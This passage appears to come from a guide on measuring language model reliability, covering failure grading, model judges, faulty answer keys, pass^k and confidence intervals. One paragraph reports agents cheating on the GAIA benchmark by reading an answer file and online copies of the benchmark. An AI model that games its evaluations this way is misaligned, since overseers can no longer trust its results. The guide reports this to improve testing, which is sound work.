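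Even an assessor who doesn't know the mix of tasks can say that the overall failure rate lies between 3% and 12%, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the rates that go into it. A reliability profile with a row for each task is worth keeping because the office can recalculate the average when the mix changes, without testing the model again.

Ranges do not help if the work changes within a task, which is another case of the generality problem. For example, the 12% figure for claim checks would no longer hold if caseworkers stopped attaching tenancy agreements.

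### Writing a failure rule

A clumsy phrase and an omitted court deadline are both faults in a summary, but an office that counts them equally will learn little about its risks. Zhao recommends grading failures by severity and describing each grade in enough detail that independent assessors would interpret an outcome the same way. The advice office might use this scale for summaries.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
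|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contains every fact the caseworker needs, all correct and clearly worded | |
| 1 | Facts correct but wording clumsy | Repeats the same sentence twice |
| 2 | A minor fact is missing or wrong and is unlikely to affect the case | Misspells the letting agent's name |
| 3 | The error could cost the tenant money or weaken her case | Gives the arrears as £640 instead of £460 |
| 4 | The error could cost the tenant her home, or the summary discloses someone else's private details | Leaves out a court deadline |

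Suppose in one month the office's 500 summaries include 60 at grade 1, 12 at grade 2, 6 at grade 3 and 2 at grade 4. The failure rate is 16% if every fault counts, 4% if failure starts at grade 2, and 1.6% if it starts at grade 3. All three figures are correct, so the office should always give the cut-off with the rate.

The office should report the number of failures at each grade instead of an average grade. The grades 1 to 4 rank the failures, but they don't measure harm. If the office added up the grades, 60 clumsy summaries would score 60 and two missed deadlines would score 8.

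The office can test the rule by having two caseworkers grade the same 50 summaries separately. Where they disagree, the rule is probably unclear, and the office can add an example that settles the point. It should do this before the main test, because otherwise it could unintentionally adjust the rule until the model passes.

Refusals need their own rule, because a single accuracy score treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often than their predecessors, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Those models are now old, but the three categories are still useful for separating refusals from wrong answers.

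Suppose the office's present model gets 88 of 100 claim checks right and 12 wrong, while a more cautious model gets 80 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer 15. The cautious model's failure rate is 20% if refusals count as failures and 5% if they don't, compared with 12% for the present model. Whether to count refusals depends on how their consequences compare with those of wrong answers. After a refusal, a caseworker might have to spend ten minutes looking up the law, while a tenant might lose her home because of a wrong answer.

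Whether a refusal is right also depends on the request. "I can't tell without the tenancy agreement" is correct if the answer depends on the agreement and nobody has supplied it, but it is a failure if the agreement is in the prompt and settles the question. The office should record refusals separately and mark each one as justified or not.

The definition of failure also needs to include requests that produced no usable output. Xiao and Cai (2026) found in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* that the official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, dropped any question for which the system's answer was missing. A system that crashed on the hardest questions would therefore score better than one that answered them incorrectly.

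### People, fixed rules and model judges

The office can use people, a fixed rule or another language model to check outputs against its definition of failure. These methods produce different kinds of mistake and differ greatly in cost.

People can understand what a tenant needs and notice a kind of error that nobody expected, but they are slow. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts took 89 hours to review 496 attempts by AI agents at tasks that involve using software tools, or about 10.8 minutes per attempt. People also miss errors. The caseworker caught only 15 of 20 bad summaries, and Zhou and colleagues found that their participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

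A fixed rule is a program that compares an output with what it should contain. It takes little compute, returns the same result every time, and can be very accurate when the requirement is easy to state. *DocOps* (2026) presents a benchmark of document-editing tasks with automatic checks. The checks matched human judgments on 122 of 128 decisions, with three wrong passes and three wrong fails. They also detected 174 of 180 errors that the researchers had planted.

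But a mistake in a fixed rule affects every case where it applies. Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to a case, as the advice office's model does when it calculates benefits. In one of them, part of LegalBench, the system must calculate an amount of tax. The scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read a nearly perfect answer of $259,487.13 as about $26 million and marked it wrong. When Xiao and Cai corrected the program and rescored the same answers to 96 questions, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

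Fixed rules can also be too lenient. In another of the nine benchmarks, an agent has to tell managers what some equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. The scoring program checked only the cost, so a reply with the right total but the wrong answer about the budgets got full marks. Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks deliberately and in some cases examined only selected tasks, so their findings do not show how common such faults are.

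A model judge is a language model that reads an output and decides whether it meets the requirement. It can assess qualities that are hard to define with a fixed rule, such as tone and completeness, and it can read thousands of outputs. But it may be inconsistent. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one benchmark with a model judge 23 times on the same setup, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

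Model judges also have biases, some of which have changed as models improved. The best known is position bias, a tendency to prefer one of two answers because of the order they appear in. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this bias has almost disappeared. On the paper's scale, two judges from 2024 scored 37 and 21 for position bias, while no judge from 2026 scored above 6. But an answer's emotional tone or an appeal to authority swayed the newer judges as easily as the older ones.

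The evidence on length bias is mixed. The same paper found that judges from 2026 mark padded answers down, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo marked them up. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no length bias, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks or instructions. These results differ too much for an office to assume that its judge is neutral about length, or to guess whether it prefers longer or shorter answers.

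Model judges may also favour their own answers. In a comparison of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight judges did so, even those whose answers were among the worst. The quality of the answers, their order and information about who wrote them did not explain this. *Judging the Judges*, however, found that judges did not always prefer models from their own family. Using a judge from a different developer than the model under test is still sensible, since it takes little effort and removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

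The choice of judge matters most on hard cases. *Reliability without Validity* tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. It scored them with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. An office still using the judge it picked in 2024 may be getting much worse verdicts than it needs to.

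Offices can combine methods. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a system in which fixed rules check the facts first, and a model judge then assesses only what the rules cannot and cannot overturn a failed check. The system agreed with experts 95.5% of the time, though the researchers were testing their own design. The advice office could have a program compare the dates and sums in each summary with a list made by a caseworker, and use a model judge for clarity. People could then review everything that either one marks as grade 3 or 4, plus a random sample of the rest to look for errors that both missed.

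### Faulty answer keys

Even a perfect judge will misgrade some answers if the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined parts of 15 popular benchmarks. One question in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, says that someone has 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gave 2. The researchers removed 27 of the 300 SVAMP questions because they were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to 3 more. In most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

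Some of the last few per cent of errors, which people had been dismissing as faults in the questions, were the models' own. After the questions were cleaned up, most of the models still failed one about what got full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen. Several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier and may not represent current ones, but an assessor still cannot use an answer key with 5% errors to tell whether a model fails 1% of the time or 4%.

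The researchers looked for faulty questions by giving each question to several models and inspecting by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. This takes less work than checking every question, but it misses those where all the models gave the same wrong answer as the key, so their counts of faulty questions are minimums. An office can use the same method on its own test cases.

Faulty keys also affect tests of agents. In τ-bench, an agent follows a written policy to serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every task and found that, because of errors in the key, an agent that followed the policy could score at most about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. In one case the key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate that the policy did not allow. The review also found that 31 of the 50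 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks were too vague. In one example, a customer asked to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file, and the key accepted only one.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran three models again. The table gives their average scores on the airline tasks over three runs.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
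| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Fairer marking explains only part of its gain, because the researchers also made the customers' instructions clearer, which may have made the tasks easier. The tax example from LegalBench is a better test of the effect of scoring alone, because the models' answers stayed the same.

Other researchers have confirmed that the airline tasks had problems. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven tasks in which the airline's policy allowed more than one reasonable action. A later release, τ³-bench, independently changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. Its makers edited the customers' instructions and the expected actions but left the ambiguous policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on the same clause, yet the new answer key permits a workaround in one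 and forbids it in the other.

Anyone who marks a failure should therefore check whether the answer key is wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) attributes a failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, did what the user reasonably wanted, and failed mainly because of a flaw in the task or key. This strictness matters because an office that likes its model will be tempted to excuse too much. The office should also check some of the passes, since a wrong key can accept wrong answers and nobody complains about those.

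### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the office knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the failure rate. Let p be the true failure rate, d the judge's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. The judge flags a share d of the bad outputs and a share f of the good ones, so the rate it reports, r, is:

r = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

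p = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a model judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 5% of good outputs, and flags 10% of all outputs. The true failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 67 are bad, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 good ones, for a total of 100. The same formula recovers the true rate of 4% from the caseworker's 39 flags in 500 summaries, or 7.8%.

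*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected judge makes good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better. With the rates above, the judge's reported failure rate is right only when 20% of outputs fail. Below 20%, its false alarms outnumber the failures it misses, so the reported rate is too high. Above 20%, it misses more failures than it falsely flags, and the reported rate is too low. Most offices would want a failure rate well below 20%, so this judge would usually overstate theirs.

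To find d and f, people have to label a sample of outputs that the judge has also assessed. For a model that seldom fails, the false alarm rate matters most. If the judge in the example flagged 7% of good outputs instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate would fall from 6.7% to 4.1%. A much larger error in the detection rate, 70% instead of 80%, would only raise the corrected failure rate to 7.7%. The office therefore needs plenty of good outputs in its labelled sample as well as bad ones, and its final margin of error has to include the uncertainty in d and f.

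The correction fails when the judge is poor, because d and f are then close together and the formula divides by a number near zero. Small errors in either rate then cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the difference d − f before using the correction. The difference is 0.75 in the example, but it was only 0.09 when Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers to a set of biology questions, which is barely better than guessing.

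Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge once and reusing the result for other models. Lee and colleagues prove that reuse is safe if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it or how it is written. That condition can fail. On the same biology questions, Mistral Large had a difference of 0.38 for answers by another model, Qwen 2.5. Applying one model's correction to both led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. A judge that spots errors well in summaries can also miss them in letters, so the office should measure its judge separately for each task, and again when it changes the model.

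The formula corrects the total number of bad outputs to about 67 of 1,000, but it doesn't identify which ones are bad, so the office still has 100 flagged outputs to review. About 13 of the outputs the judge passed are also bad.

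## Run each test several times and in several wordings

Running every test once gives an estimate of a model's average failure rate. It does not show whether the model would fail the same tests again, or whether it would have passed them with different wording. To find out, an assessor has to repeat each test and vary its wording.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use two measures to summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and it is useful when software can identify a successful attempt, as a proof checker can. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and it is useful when people need the right answer every time.

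If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the formulas are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c, k) is 0 if c is smaller than k. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 6 runs, so its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose 4 of the 6 runs, and every choice includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 choices leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

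Raising the success rate to the fourth power, which here gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, overestimates pass^4 on average, because good luck in a small sample raises the result by more than equally bad luck lowers it. Counting the choices avoids this bias. An estimate from six runs of one task is still very rough, so researchers average over many tasks.

### Two models with the same success rate

Two models can each get 90% of claim checks right in different ways. An erratic model has a 90% chance of success on every claim, while a consistent model always gets the same 90% of claims right and the other 10% wrong.

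| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Consistent | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The consistent model is usually easier to work with, provided people can identify what its failures have in common. If the failures all concern lodgers, caseworkers can check those claims by hand and use the model's other answers. The erratic model could be wrong about any claim, so caseworkers would have to check them all. Consistent failures are also easier to fix because developers can reproduce them.

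However, repetition can expose the erratic model's mistakes. If its runs are independent, asking three times and taking the majority verdict raises its success rate from 90% to 97.2%. Repetition doesn't help with the consistent model, which makes the same mistakes each time. The consistent model may therefore be the worse choice if the claims it gets wrong have nothing visible in common.

Real models fall between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing tasks, reports how often recent models passed a task once and how often they passed it in all eight runs.

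| Model | pass@1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were equally accurate, but there was almost no task that Kimi K3 passed every time. GPT-6 Astra scored well above Gemini 3.8 Flash on single attempts but below it on pass^8, which counts a task only if the model passes all eight attempts. Claude Opus 5.5's pass^8 was higher than the 5% it would have had with a 69% chance of passing each task on any attempt, so its successes must have been concentrated on tasks it could do reliably.

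### Changing the wording

Repeating an identical prompt shows only the variation caused by randomness in the system. Users also word the same request differently, which adds another source of variation. At temperature 0, a model might give one answer almost every time to one wording and a different answer almost every time to another.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping the model's output deterministic and changing only the wording. Software generated the paraphrases and filtered them strictly, so they vary less than real users' wordings. The paper therefore treats its figures as lower bounds on how unstable the answers are.

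A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a prompt, so the right answer stays the same. Other variants change a detail, such as the amount of rent, and may change the answer, but they test the same skill at the same difficulty. Small edits can change more than an assessor intends. For example, "four weeks' notice" is not a fair paraphrase of "a month's notice", because most months are longer than four weeks.

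### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both repeated runs and variants to test language models on tasks that most people find easy. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, started with simple mistakes by language models that people had shared on social media. They grouped the mistakes by skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and wrote new prompts for each skill.

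They kept a prompt only if it was simple, easy to relate to and surprising for a model to fail, and if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then wrote four variants of each prompt and kept only those that had caused a failure among seven models. This produced 315 families of five prompts.

Four people tried each original prompt using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They got 80.3% right, with a median time of 1.5 minutes. The researchers discarded 64 families in which fewer than three of the four people had solved the original, and 115 more for problems such as ambiguous prompts and wrong answer keys. They also dropped one variant from each remaining family. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 58% of the prompts include an image. One family shows coloured lettering and asks for the colour of each word's second letter,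 each word's third letter, every vowel, or each word's second consonant.

People got 90.8% of the surviving originals right. Twelve of the 18 models tested had a higher pass@1 than that across the whole exam. The comparison is rough because the researchers had removed prompts that people found hard and kept prompts that models failed. They also did not measure how consistently people answer, so the models' pass^4 cannot be compared with a human figure.

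Each model answered every prompt six times without tools. To score a family, the researchers calculated pass^4 for each of its four prompts and multiplied the results, which gives the probability that all 16 draws succeed. If a model gets three prompts right in every run and the fourth in five runs out of six, the family scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 33% = 33%. If it gets any prompt right in fewer than four runs, the family scores 0. The table gives averages for five of the models.

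| Model | pass@1 | pass^4, one prompt | All 16 draws in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best on every measure in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single attempts and 29.4 points behind over whole families. Part of that gap came from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. Without the refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% over whole families.

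GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the consistent model in the earlier example. Its pass@4 was 97.9%, barely above its pass^4, so it failed about 2% of the prompts nearly every time and almost never failed the rest. If its failures had been spread evenly over all the prompts, it would have passed all 16 draws only about 70% of the time. So repeating a prompt this model has already answered correctly would reveal very little, but a variant might reveal a weakness. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes.

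Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because at least one of the 16 draws succeeded in almost every family. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a model that always solves three prompts in a family but cannot solve the fourth would also pass this test.

A model that failed one prompt in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Each of the 12 best models failed only one prompt in 61% to 85% of the families where it had any failures. Different models often failed the same prompt. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models failed that prompt in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts produced only 11 failures in total.

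That variant may be harder than the others. The researchers reviewed its logic and answer, but people attempted only the original prompts, so nobody has shown that the variants are equally easy for people.

The next table gives the chance of passing all 16 draws for each type of task.

| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
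| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 79.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 17.2% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Only 18 families test reasoning and language, so small differences in that column mean little. Models had the most difficulty with images. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with them. A model used as a judge attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception. An office that uses both typed agreements and photographs of rent books should therefore test a model on each separately.

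In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. A model could make the same kind of mistake with an otherwise standard tenancy agreement that contains one unusual clause.

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write before they answer. Raising it from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of passing all 16 draws from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all the gain came from tasks without much visual work. Its score for maths and algorithms rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score for vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 35.3% to 67.6% overall, and Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both settings. An office that lowers the setting to save money should repeat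 its tests.

Models and people did poorly at different skills. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 skills by people's accuracy and by models' accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.64 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings, and 0 no relationship). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest skills. The human figures cover all 315 original prompts and the models' figures only the 136 that remained, so the comparison applies only to the order of the skills, not the size of the differences. The result is still a good reason to include tests that look too easy to bother with.

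The researchers kept prompts that models had failed, so these scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The exam is therefore closer to debug testing than to acceptance testing. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not chosen because those models had failed them, but new models may share weaknesses with older ones. GPT-6.2 Astra probably fails far fewer than 2% of everyday requests that are this simple. The exam also has no long legal documents, so an office's failure rate could be higher or lower than a model's score suggests.

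### Four dimensions of an agent's reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested agents on longer tasks. They identified four dimensions that recur in how fields such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and defined twelve measures across them.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing changes? | How well outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs match across runs |
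| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence indicate when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How much harm can its failures do? | The share of tasks without a broken rule, and the severity of violations |

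An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the formula measures only whether outcomes match. Over many runs, the erratic model from the earlier example would score 0.64 and the consistent model 1.

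The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that Cuadron and colleagues had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Setting the temperature to 0 removes one source of randomness, so agents may be less consistent at the settings people normally use.

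GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with realistic typos and abbreviations. In other tests, software introduced faults, such as timeouts or server errors, into 20% of tool calls, or changed date formats and the names of data fields.

Agents can also cheat. While auditing their GAIA setup, the researchers found that agents could read a file containing the answers, and that many had directly accessed online copies of the benchmark. They blocked access to both before producing the final results. An office that tests an agent with access to its files should keep the answer key where the agent cannot reach it.

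Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the two years while overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They left safety out of the average because one catastrophic failure in a hundred tasks would barely change the result.

The separate measures are more useful than the overall reliability score, which averages them. In the results published on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room to improve, while predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency because it fails so regularly, and an agent that succeeds four times as often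 scores only 0.69. Some of the apparent stagnation therefore comes from how the researchers defined and averaged the measures.

Agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not in others. They tended to use the same types of action in each run, but in a different order. Their costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

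Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but some lost much of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded. The losses were worse on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a request can spend the rest of the task searching for the wrong thing. An agent can also get a perfect robustness score even though its results are unstable. If rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same and so the score doesn't drop.

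Recent models were better than older ones at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on the GAIA benchmark they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

**Safety.** Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that has done poorly at judging difficult comparisons, so these results are less certain than those for accuracy.

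Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistency as a Testable Property* that agents which withstood rewording were brittle when the task's surroundings changed. In one test, the agent had to retrieve the description of a software bug from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton reached a different conclusion about robustness, but they tested milder changes. They acknowledge that their range of changes was narrow, so their high scores do not show that an agent will keep working after an office replaces its case-management system.

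### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Researchers need to measure reliability as well as accuracy, because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they say that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

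How much a separate measurement of pass^k adds depends on the model's average success rate and on k. If a model's average success rate is a, its long-run pass^k (the chance that it passes a task on all k attempts) must lie between aᵏ, if it is equally likely to pass every task, and a, if it always passes some tasks and always fails the others. With 90% accuracy, pass^4 can be anywhere from 66% to 90%. With 99% accuracy, the range narrows to between 96% and 99%, so a separate measurement adds little. But the range widens again as k grows, and the same model's pass^100 could be anywhere from 37% to 99%.

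The objection is strongest when someone only wants to rank models. On *Humanity's First Exam*, ranking the 18 models by pass@1 gives almost the same order as ranking them by their chance of passing all 16 draws. The six most accurate agents on the Princeton tracker are also the six with the highest overall reliability. Someone deciding which answers to check needs more than a ranking, and the results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show how much two equally accurate models can differ.

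Even perfect accuracy on a fixed test would not show how well a model performs on other wordings. An agent can also reach the right result by breaking a rule, for example by changing the correct booking without first verifying the customer's identity.

Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time. A caseworker need not mind if two drafts of a letter differ in wording, as long as both contain the right facts.

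### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that a single success rate hides how much results vary between runs and with the way a task is presented. Both also found that reasoning generally helps. They seem to disagree about model size. Larger models from the same company usually did better on *Humanity's First Exam*, while the Princeton researchers often found smaller models equally consistent. At least part of this difference comes from the measures used, since pass^4 counts only repeated success, while outcome consistency also counts repeated failure.

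Their findings about progress are harder to compare. In late November 2026 Princeton's tracker still covered the same 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, while *Humanity's First Exam* mainly tested later models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in both studies, but Kelly and colleagues had used them to select prompts that models fail, which probably lowered the two models' scores.

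Reliability on the exam has improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the models used for selection, had a pass@1 of 87.2% and passed all 16 draws 54.2% of the time. The later GPT-6.2 Sol reached 97.3% and 86.9% on the same measures, so Princeton's finding of slow progress may not hold for newer models on short, simple tasks. Results on long tasks look less encouraging. The *FinancialAuditBench* results include models newer than any on the tracker, and the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, passed only 44% of the tasks in all eight runs.

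### Repeating tests in the advice office

The advice office could take 40 claims, write each in three wordings based on prompts its caseworkers have used, and run each wording four times. The table shows illustrative results for four of the claims, as the number of correct answers out of four runs.

| Subject of the claim | Full sentence | Short question | Caseworker's shorthand | Possible response |
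|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 4 | 4 | 4 | None needed on this evidence |
| Rent increases | 3 | 2 | 3 | Run such checks several times and review any disagreement |
| Lodgers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Put the relevant law in the prompt, or check by hand |
| Notice periods | 4 | 4 | 0 | Give caseworkers a standard form of question |

The average over all 12 answers treats the three wordings as equally common, so the office should weight each wording by how often caseworkers use it.

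It should also be careful about drawing conclusions from a single claim. A model with a 10% chance of getting the claim about deposits wrong each time it is asked would still get all 12 answers right 28% of the time. A pattern across several claims on the same subject is stronger evidence. The full test produces 480 answers, but they cover only 40 claims.

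## Work out how many tests are needed and how far the results carry

A test covers only some of the cases a model will meet, so the measured failure rate depends partly on which cases the assessor picked. Suppose the true failure rate of the advice office's model on summaries is 4%. Random samples of 200 summaries will contain 8 failures on average, but about one in ten will contain 4 or fewer, and about one in ten will contain 12 or more. The office has only one sample, so it could easily record a failure rate of 2% or 6%.

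### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The textbook version uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. For a measured failure rate p in n tests, it is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one. For 8 failures in 200, the interval is 1.3% to 6.7%. If the model passes every test, the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never fail.

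The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.04 and n = 200, the formula becomes (0.0496 ± 0.0288) / 1.0192, which gives an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. The true rate could therefore be nearly double the measured one. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tests. For example, 32 failures in 800 summaries give an interval of 2.8% to 5.6%.

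Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the methods on simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The Wilson interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, even in small samples.

The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the simulation included few models that rarely fail, and the textbook interval is much worse for those. If a model fails 1% of the time, the textbook interval from 300 tests contains the true failure rate only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for the Wilson interval.

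Both intervals allow only for chance. Neither corrects for a sample that left out the difficult documents.

### When a test finds no failures

A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests in a row. For small p, this chance falls to 5% after about 3/p tests, so an assessor needs about that many tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below p. Equivalently, after n tests without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

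Showing that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in a serious failure, as in Zhao's example, takes 119 independent tests without a failure. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299.

A good model can easily fail such a strict standard. One with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 30% chance of passing all 119 tests. The assessor can instead plan, for example, 188 tests and allow at most one failure. Meeting that standard also shows that the failure rate is below 2.5%.

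She has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose she starts with 119 tests and extends to 188 only if she sees one failure. A model that fails exactly 2.5% of the time would then have about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it could pass at either 119 or 188 tests.

The rule also holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches 80% of failures, 119 apparent passes show only that the true failure rate is below about 3.1%.

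### Why repeated runs are not independent

Two tests are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Repeated runs of the same case are usually not independent. The office's model got the claim about lodgers wrong in all 12 runs, and after the first few failures the rest were predictable. The same is true of variants of one case and of several questions about one tenancy agreement.

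Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between cases. It is 0 for the erratic model described earlier, which has the same chance of failing every claim, and 1 for the consistent model, which always fails the same claims.

The design effect is the factor by which this dependence reduces the information in a test:

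design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

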